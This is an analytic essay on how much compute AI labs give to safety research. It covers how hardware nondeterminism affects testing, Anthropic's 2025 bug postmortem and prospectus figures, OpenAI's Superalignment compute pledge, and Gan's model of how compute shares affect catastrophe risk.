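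A system built for fast inference may not have a convenient place to insert code that copies a model's intermediate numbers. Compilers and engineers combine several operations into one kernel to save time, so some of these numbers exist only briefly in a chip's small working memory and never reach the main memory, where a researcher could copy them. The researcher has to split the kernel, which slows the model, or write a version that exports the numbers. Different platforms combine different operations, so a tool that works on TPUs may need substantial changes for Trainium.

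Splitting a model across chips adds to the work of building interpretability tools for each platform. If eight chips each hold part of a layer, the tool must collect eight sets of activations and send any edit back to the right chips. On another platform, the same layer might occupy four chips or sixteen. Interpretability teams therefore gain less than one would expect from the gigawatts a new supplier adds, at least until someone builds tools for its chips.

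### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero. Even then, the same question often gets different answers when it is repeated.

The cause is rounding. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. It computes 1000 + 4 as 1004 and rounds this to 1000, then adds another 4 and gets 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

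Each layer of a model involves sums of thousands of numbers, which a chip splits into parts, adds in parallel and then combines. The fastest way to split a sum depends on the chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used software to search for the fastest settings for nine typical multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU. The selected settings were the same on all three GPUs for only three of the multiplications. The GPUs' matrix circuits also round slightly differently from one generation to the next, and Nvidia does not document how.

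Batch size has a similar effect on a single chip. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in the batch can change how the chip splits its sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that the same request gets different answers at temperature zero. An identical batch would give an identical result, but users don't control how many other people are sending requests, so the variation looks random to them. This happens on TPUs too.

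Most of these differences don't change the text, because they matter only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. But once one token changes, the model continues from different text and the answers can diverge. In the small models that Cooper and colleagues tested, the top token was less than about 10 percent more probable than the runner-up at around 1 percent of positions, or about ten times in a 1,000-token answer. Switching GPUs typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 6 percent, which is enough to reverse many of these near-ties. Depending on the model and test, 31 to 100 percent of problems got different text on at least two of the three GPU types. These were all Nvidia chips with the same software, so I expect at least as much variation between a TPU and a Trainium chip.

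Outputs can differ in text and still get the same score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, but the competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

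### What this means for tests of rare behaviour

Averages hide the cases that safety testers often care about most. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

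This difference is harmless, but a model could split in the same way between refusing a dangerous request and helping with it. A tester who ran the prompt once at temperature zero would probably see the common answer and might assume the model always gives it. If users sent a million such requests, the rare answer would appear about 8,000 times.

Testers can avoid this mistake by sampling repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues recommend using random sampling, running each test many times and reporting error bars. Rounding differences then add only a little to the existing randomness, and they have no obvious tendency to make a model behave worse. If a team runs 3,000 independent tests and never sees a behaviour, it can be about 95 percent confident that the behaviour's rate is below 1 in 1,000 under those conditions.

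A software bug or a lower-precision format could raise the rate of a behaviour on one of a lab's four platforms and leave the others unchanged. A team needs about 23,500 runs per platform for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing one behaviour in one model on all four platforms therefore takes 94,000 runs. Additional compute would help here, if testers get to use it.

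### Three bugs in August 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) shows in detail how platform-specific faults can escape testing. It describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025.

One was a routing error that sent some requests to servers Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. This could have happened even if Anthropic had used only one kind of chip.

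The other two bugs affected Anthropic's TPU servers. A faulty configuration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third bug was in the compiler. Claude computed token probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because TPUs handle those faster. Different parts of the calculation could then rank different tokens as most probable, and sometimes the top token disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when its engineers thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The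 same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments. These missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give the right final answer. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made users' complaints hard to connect. Anthropic reported worse answers, not dangerous ones, so this isn't evidence that mixed hardware has made Claude unsafe. But a safety test that ran only on Trainium or Nvidia chips could not have found either TPU bug, however often the team repeated it.

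The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. That should worry interpretability researchers, because their tools also add operations to a running model, and inserting code to look for the fault might have made it disappear.

Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method, moved more operations to 32 bits and accepted a small loss of speed. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. These tests are probably the most useful change for a lab with several platforms, because they check the model on the hardware that people use.

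### Making results reproducible

Software can remove much of the variation, but it slows the work. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 of its answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, they increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. These kernels don't guarantee the same answer on another type of chip.

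Cooper and colleagues went further and kept the order of additions the same across three generations of Nvidia GPU. In 11 of their 12 combinations of model and test, every answer matched on all three. In the other, the answer to one problem differed because of a part of the model they had not rewritten. Their method avoids the matrix circuits that make recent GPUs so fast, so it loses much of the speed advantage of a newer chip. The models were also small enough to run on one GPU, whereas Claude needs many. They describe matching results across chips from different vendors, the case that matters for Anthropic, as an open problem.

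Differences that appear to come from hardware can have other causes. One tested model had a template that inserted the current date into each prompt. When the tests ran past midnight, up to 38 percent of the prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs, but the changed date caused the whole difference. A lab comparing four platforms needs to hold details like this constant before attributing differences to the chips.

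Reproducibility also affects experiments that train models. In reinforcement learning, labs often use different software to generate a model's attempts and to train on them. If rounding differs between the two stages, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that made the attempts. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the team ignored this difference, but went smoothly when they applied a standard statistical correction or made the two stages match exactly. A lab that generates attempts on Trainium and trains on TPUs would presumably have to rely on the correction, since exact matching across vendors' chips doesn't exist yet.

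### Designing future chips

Anthropic also has some influence on chip design. According to Amazon, Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily with those at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, about subjects ranging from low-level code to the architecture of future Trainium chips. Amazon uses Anthropic's feedback from training Claude in its designs. The AMD partnership is about software, and the April agreement with Google and Broadcom mentions no role for Anthropic in designing TPUs.

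Anthropic is also planning its own chip. NDTV's *Anthropic Exploring Possibility Of Designing Its Own AI chips* reported in April 2026 that the company had no dedicated team yet, and that designing an advanced chip can cost about half a billion dollars. By August, Anthropic had confirmed the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Martindale's *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (2026) describes an inference chip that Samsung would reportedly manufacture. Wang's *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (2026) attributes the project to the processor shortage.

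The companies' stated aims for this design work are performance, cost and supply. None concerns safety research or protecting model weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal to copy the model. AMD's Helios racks do include processors that encrypt network traffic, but this is a general feature that Microsoft will also get.

Anthropic could ask for more than this. Interpretability researchers would benefit from a fast way to copy activations out of a chip, and testers would benefit from documented rounding and a mode that always adds numbers in the same order. A chip could also protect weights by keeping them encrypted until it has verified the software requesting them. Anthropic may have raised some of these ideas in private. But if most of its feedback comes from training runs, as Amazon's description suggests, the chips will mainly get better at training.

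### Whether several suppliers help safety research

The main reason to use several suppliers is to get more compute. Brown said in September 2026 that finding enough compute was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". No single supplier seems able to provide all the compute Anthropic wants, and a delay at one does less damage if the others deliver. This also protects safety teams, which are likely to be among the first to lose chips in a shortage.

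Running experiments on mixed hardware takes engineering time and makes results less certain, but some teams are affected more than others. Anthropic has to keep Claude working on every platform it serves customers from, so behavioural testers are little affected and can use the extra chips almost immediately. Interpretability teams may need to spend months building tools before a new platform is useful to them. I think the extra capacity is still worth having for safety research overall, though I'm less confident of that for interpretability.

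A team can avoid most of the trouble with mixed hardware by doing all its work on one platform. This makes its results easier to reproduce, but the team can't use idle chips elsewhere, and it learns less about the versions of Claude that customers use on other hardware. A reasonable compromise would be to develop an experiment on one platform and repeat only the most important tests on the others.

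## Anthropic's prospectus: where the compute goes

A company must file a prospectus describing its finances, contracts and risks before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, amended it three times in November, and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus is the fullest public account so far of one lab's compute.

The October version had some large gaps. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the table of contractual obligations had been blank since Anthropic's first confidential draft in June. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November and added its third-quarter results.

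### The bill for the first half of 2026

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. It published the cost of serving its paying customers but not a full breakdown by use, and Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share of 2026 bill | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
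| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | At most 27% | Costs from Anthropic, share from Tom's Hardware |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12 billion | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

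The cost of serving customers presumably includes some non-compute costs, such as support staff, so it is an upper limit on the compute customers used. The estimate for free access is also an upper limit. Training, research and internal use may therefore have taken more than the 66 percent that remains after subtracting both from the total.

That last category includes safety research, capability research and all the work Claude does for Anthropic's own staff. That work may be a large part of the category. In September, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

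Spending on this category grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers only a little more than doubled. Some of that growth may have gone to safety teams, but the numbers would be the same if all of it had gone to training stronger models.

Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that about $5 billion of this went to short-term capacity. Because that capacity costs more than capacity under long contracts, the bill probably grew faster than the amount of computing. If it cost one and a half times as much, for example, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term prices, and the whole quarter's compute about $8.2 billion. That is 47 percent more than the second quarter's $5.6 billion, whereas the actual bill rose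 by 77 percent.

The November amendments do not appear to have changed the first-half figures. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives a nine-month compute bill of $18.8 billion, which matches the sum of the first-half and third-quarter figures. But there seems to be no published breakdown by use for the third quarter, so the 66 percent figure may be out of date.

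### The main contracts

Tom's Hardware compiled the terms of the largest contracts from the October filing.

| Supplier | Chip | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPU, leased | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPU | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027 |
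| Google | TPU | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPU | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a material breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only after a material breach or missed delivery or availability targets |
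| Lambda | Nvidia GPU | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly: $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda doesn't secure its site in time |
| AMD | MI450 GPU | Over $20 billion expected, none of it fixed | From 2027 | Only if AMD commits a material breach |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPU | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery and other conditions |

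Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, probably in December 2026. Six months at that rate would cost more than twice Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of 2026.

If customer demand fell, Anthropic could give notice on the SpaceXAI chips, but it would still have to pay for most of its TPUs and Trainium chips. Any idle capacity available to safety researchers would therefore probably be on those two platforms. A team whose tools work only on Nvidia GPUs would benefit much less from it.

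### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's future compute spending range from $518 billion to $901 billion. The lowest comes from a confidential draft that Reuters described in September, in a report that CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Tom's Hardware and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) both used the October filing but counted different things. Anthropic published its own total in November.

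| Total | Version of the filing | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported 29 September | Contracts with six partners |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | Forlini's count: $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | Tom's Hardware's sum of every deal in the contract table |
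| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's total for purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

Tom's Hardware's range can be reproduced by adding three amounts to the first total of $518 billion. The six partners in the draft were Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and AMD. By late October, the SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google contracts had grown by a combined $53 billion. The public filing also listed contracts with Nscale and Lambda, together worth $86 billion, and the $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for delivery from 2028.

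Forlini's lower range is harder to explain. She describes the $417 billion as a deal Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025, but several of the largest contracts date from April 2026 or later. The date may be a mistake.

Anthropic's own total includes contracts it signed after the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It leaves out $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed dollar commitment. That is about what the later TPU capacity and the AMD deal would cost together, so Anthropic has probably excluded both. Without them, the contracts in the table come to $637 billion, which leaves roughly $260 billion of Anthropic's total unaccounted for. Some of this may be rent under Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide and manage data centres for Anthropic. Forlini puts that rent at $125.2 billion over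 five years.

Anthropic expects about half of the $900.9 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, and much of the rest runs as late as 2045. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. For a safety researcher estimating how many chips there will be next year, that figure is more useful than the total, although it measures payments due rather than working chips.

### One pool with a queue

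Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to chips in its shared pool. CNN Chile adds that Anthropic allocates capacity where it is most productive.

That is the closest thing to an allocation rule in the published accounts, but it leaves open what counts as productive. Anthropic can measure the value of compute used to serve customers by revenue, and of compute used for capability research by better scores or cheaper training. A safety test that finds nothing wrong produces none of these, even when Anthropic was right to run it, so somebody has to judge its value.

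Customers want more compute than Anthropic has, so giving compute to safety research costs the company revenue, and we can roughly estimate how much. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent at most $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or almost $7 of revenue per dollar spent. Moving 1 percent of its compute spending, about $90 million, from those customers to safety research would have cost around $610 million in revenue, or nearly 4 percent.

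The true cost would probably be lower. Anthropic could turn away its least profitable customers first, or raise prices until demand fell. It could also buy replacement compute on the short-term market, if any was available. The lost hours would then cost Anthropic more than $90 million but presumably far less than $610 million.

Anthropic may also be unable to switch some of the compute in the customers' 27 percent to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control the chips that run its models there.

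When safety teams take compute from capability research, the loss is a slower or weaker next model, which has no such price. Anthropic seems to value capability research very highly. It used only about a quarter of its compute for paying customers, even though that brought in almost $7 of revenue per dollar. A lab does have to train a model before it can sell it, and demand varies over the day, but if Anthropic had cared only about revenue in those six months, it would surely have given customers more compute.

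In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having its models help build better ones, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. On this reading, safety teams compete for compute less with customers than with capability researchers, whose work the company regards as essential to its survival.

Anthropic's finances could make this competition easier or harder. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share sale and a private placement with business partners raised about $105 billion more. The combined total is more than three times what falls due by September 2027, so Anthropic can afford to give up some revenue for now.

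After that, the bills grow quickly. The commitments in the 2 November amendment imply payments averaging about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Revenue is growing fast enough that Anthropic may well be able to pay, but if growth slowed, it would have a strong reason to move compute from research to serving customers.

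On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure" and would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company's staff would have to spend more of their effort checking that its systems are safe, but the quoted remarks contain no promise about compute.

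### The missing safety share

Press coverage of the prospectus appears to give no figure for safety research, in dollars or as a share of compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, mentions that the 2 November amendment added text on AI safety, but no outlet seems to have reported a safety share from it.

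Anthropic did publish other figures that could embarrass it. According to Mint, for instance, it estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service.

If safety research received 1 percent of compute in the first half of 2026, it cost about $90 million, or about $450 million at the 5 percent that Gan assumes. The published accounts are consistent with both shares, and also with 0.1 percent or 20 percent. We know only that spending on safety research was part of the $5.93 billion or more that went to training, research and internal use.

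If a gigawatt of equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and holds about 400,000 chips, then $90 million would run roughly 8,500 chips for six months and $450 million would run about 42,000. The larger budget would cover more than twice the cluster Meta used for Llama 3, and the smaller one about half. These chip counts are probably too high for Anthropic, since renting usually costs more than owning, but the ratio between them would be the same.

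The uncertainty will grow with the contracts. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. One percent of that is about $1 billion.

### Why a company might not publish the figure

Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained the omission, so I can only guess why it left the figure out. One possible reason is competition. Forlini quotes a warning in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into Anthropic's compute needs and use it against the company. A detailed split would show them how much Anthropic spends on training its next models. But I don't find this a convincing reason to withhold the safety share alone. Rivals can already estimate that at least 66 percent goes to training, research and internal use, and they would learn little more from knowing that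 safety accounts for 5 of those percentage points.

A better reason is that the line between safety and capability research is blurred, and a company that runs all its jobs in one pool may not label them by purpose. US law makes companies liable for materially false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to object to a number that could double or halve depending on how someone classified a few large projects. Anthropic could publish its definition along with a range, though that would take some work and might still invite lawsuits.

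A published share would also become a standard for judging the company. If Anthropic reported 5 percent one year and 3 percent the next, critics would call the drop a retreat, even if safety teams had more chips than before. Keeping the number private lets Anthropic move compute between teams without having to defend each change.

A high share of compute for safety might also worry investors, while a low one would disappoint people who take Anthropic's mission seriously. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that Anthropic has to show investors that safety is a business advantage "and not a reason for slower growth". Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus already plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. If he's right, the true share could be higher than investors would like, but a company would also keep quiet about an embarrassingly low share.

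It may also be that nobody with the power to demand the number asked for it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit, but that duty doesn't include a minimum amount of compute.

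## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and later proposals for a safety share

Anthropic's prospectus apparently doesn't state a share of compute for safety research, but OpenAI had publicly promised one three years earlier. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the effort. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

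### Twenty percent of what

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described this as a fifth of the compute OpenAI already had. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could reasonably have thought the pledge also covered future purchases.

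The team didn't know how to interpret the promise, according to the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). One person familiar with the team's work said nobody ever told it whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

These readings lead to very different amounts once a lab's compute grows. Suppose it triples every year, and let one unit be a full year's use of the compute the lab had at the start. The lab then has 1 unit in the first year, 3 in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth, or 40 in total.

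| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of the lab's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including new purchases | 8 units | 20% |
| 20% of the starting capacity, every year | 0.8 units | 2% |
| 5% of the starting capacity, every year | 0.2 units | 0.5% |

I think the second reading best fits the words "secured to date". Under it, the safety share falls from 20 percent in the first year to 6.7, 2.2 and then 0.7 percent over the next three, because the safety allocation stays at 0.2 units while total compute triples each year, from 1 unit to 27. If compute only doubles each year, the share after three years is 2.5 percent, and if it quadruples, 0.3 percent.

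On that reading, none of the deals OpenAI signed after July 2023 increases the amount of compute it pledged to safety research. The 10-gigawatt letter of intent with Nvidia would not have increased it even if the deal had gone exactly to plan.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never got close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra GPUs, known as "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

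The six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Sam Altman said it had never done so. Their account is still fairly strong evidence, because Leike said something similar under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". But nobody has published the team's chip-hours, so we don't know how large the shortfall was.

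The people Kahn interviewed disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and lost influence after Altman returned. One said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. Several thought that only Sutskever had enough standing to win arguments over chips. If they were right, the team's compute depended more on his standing than on OpenAI's public pledge.

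The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company had to do more on safety as its models became more consequential. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn reports don't mention the 20 percent pledge.

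OpenAI could argue that it hasn't broken the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", so compute for other safety teams might count. If its compute has tripled every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is now less than 1 percent of its total, and OpenAI may well use more than that for safety research already. That would satisfy the wording of the pledge, but I doubt it's what Leike had in mind when he said 20 percent was not a small amount.

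### Proposals since the pledge

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan's summary. This isn't quite a compute share for safety research, because budgets also pay for salaries and "ethical use" is broader than safety research. It also leaves out compute for customers. Gan assumes that 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A third of the 55 percent for research would be about 18 percent of all compute, or between three and four times the assumed safety share.

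In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed minimum shares of compute for certain uses as one of several ways for the US government to slow frontier development. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a lab that must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. A lab could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Labs couldn't buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, since either would turn serving customers into a hidden form of capability research. The group developed the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

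In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and "make wise use of the time we gain". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing. But a slower lab doesn't automatically spend a larger share of its compute on safety research. If the share stays at 5 percent, an extra year adds another year of research at that level.

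In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing in general. Going by these headings, a minimum share of compute for safety isn't one of the principles, although embedded evaluators might be able to check such a share if a lab promised it. Gan points out that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September doesn't set aside any compute for safety research either.

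### How Gan's model works

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to ask which use of compute should shrink to make room for more safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. With the 50, 5 and 45 percent shares, this period lasts 18 months, and the lab's compute doubles every six months.

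The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets:

speed ∝ √(x × K) × productivity of the current model

Here K is the lab's total compute and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. Halving x cuts the speed to about 71 percent of what it was. Productivity rises tenfold over the period because stronger models do research faster.

Safety research builds up knowledge, S, at a rate that depends on the safety share s:

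learning rate ∝ ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

The first half is what the lab learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying the models its customers use. The second half needs compute and has diminishing returns, so raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. The hazard, meaning the chance of this happening in a given month, is

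hazard = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up while the lab operates a model of a given ability, because the model gets repeated chances to do harm. Step risk comes from making the model more capable, no matter how fast that happens. The last factor reduces both risks as safety knowledge grows. At the 5 percent share, eight months of learning halves every later hazard.

Gan chose the hazard so that it would add up to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over 18 months. That number comes from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate how a risk limit would work. The same example assumes that careful regulation could bring the risk down to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. The model can be used to work out what follows from these guesses, but not to check whether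 they are right.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

If the lab takes compute from customers, their service suffers immediately, but new models still arrive on time. If it takes one percentage point from capability research instead, the takeoff period ends about three days later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level of capability. Gan finds that a point taken from research therefore reduces hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

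The delay also makes customers wait longer for better AI models. They may have to wait longer for more compute too, because in this model capability research stops at the end of the period and frees its half of the chips. If customers could use all of those chips immediately, they would have 95 percent of the lab's compute, so they would lose a lot with each day of delay. Taking the extra safety compute from customers would then do less harm than taking it from capability research. If customers couldn't use more than their original 45 percent, they would lose little from the delay, and it would be better to take the compute from capability research. The two choices do equal harm when the customer share after the period ends is about 64 percent.

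The assumption that capability research stops matters a lot. Real labs might carry on, and then finishing would free few chips for customers. That seems closer to the second case, which would favour taking compute from capability research.

Other assumptions can also reverse the answer. If capability research already has more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute, each percentage point taken from it causes so little delay that it becomes the better source of compute for safety, however much customers can use. Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal work, so Anthropic's capability research could still be below the threshold.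 Each further point taken from customers also hurts them more than the last, so once safety research grows beyond a certain level, capability research should give up some compute as well.

### Why early safety research does more

Gan compares several plans that reduce customers' service by the same amount, about two months of what they would normally receive during the period. All of them take the extra safety compute from customers and leave capability research at 50 percent.

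| Plan | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, later 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Safety research does more when it is done early, because its findings reduce all the hazard that comes later. Using compute for it early also takes less away from customers, because the models they lose access to are weaker and the lab has fewer chips to serve them with.

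The lab in the two-stage plan switches to 5 percent after 30 percent of the capability gains, which takes about 12 of the 18 months by Gan's formula. Progress is slow at first and then very fast, so the last six months account for almost 90 percent of the hazard. The lab does most of its extra safety research in the first year, while the hazard is still fairly low, to prepare for those six months.

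The drop from 75 to 51 percent comes from an assumed scenario and isn't an estimate of what safety research would achieve. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the same method gives 14 percent. If a 12-month pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent instead of 40, the best of these plans would leave it at 58 percent.

I'm more doubtful about the timing result. The model assumes that stronger AI makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. If AI systems also become good safety researchers, it might be better to save some of the compute for them. Gan finds that safety research would have to become at least about three times as productive over the period before waiting could be worthwhile, which seems plausible if capability research improves tenfold. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time to come late, when smarter systems can help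 with alignment. It criticises constant compute shares because most of the delay they cause comes early.

### What a bigger compute deal does at a constant share

If a lab signs a large compute deal and keeps its safety share at 5 percent, both its safety teams and its capability researchers get more chips, so dangerous models arrive sooner. Gan doesn't report this case, but readers can use the model's equations to calculate the effect of a deal that doubles the lab's compute from the first day of the takeoff period.

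| What the lab does with twice the compute | Shares for capability, safety and customers | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, for comparison | 50 / 5 / 45 | 18 months | 75% |
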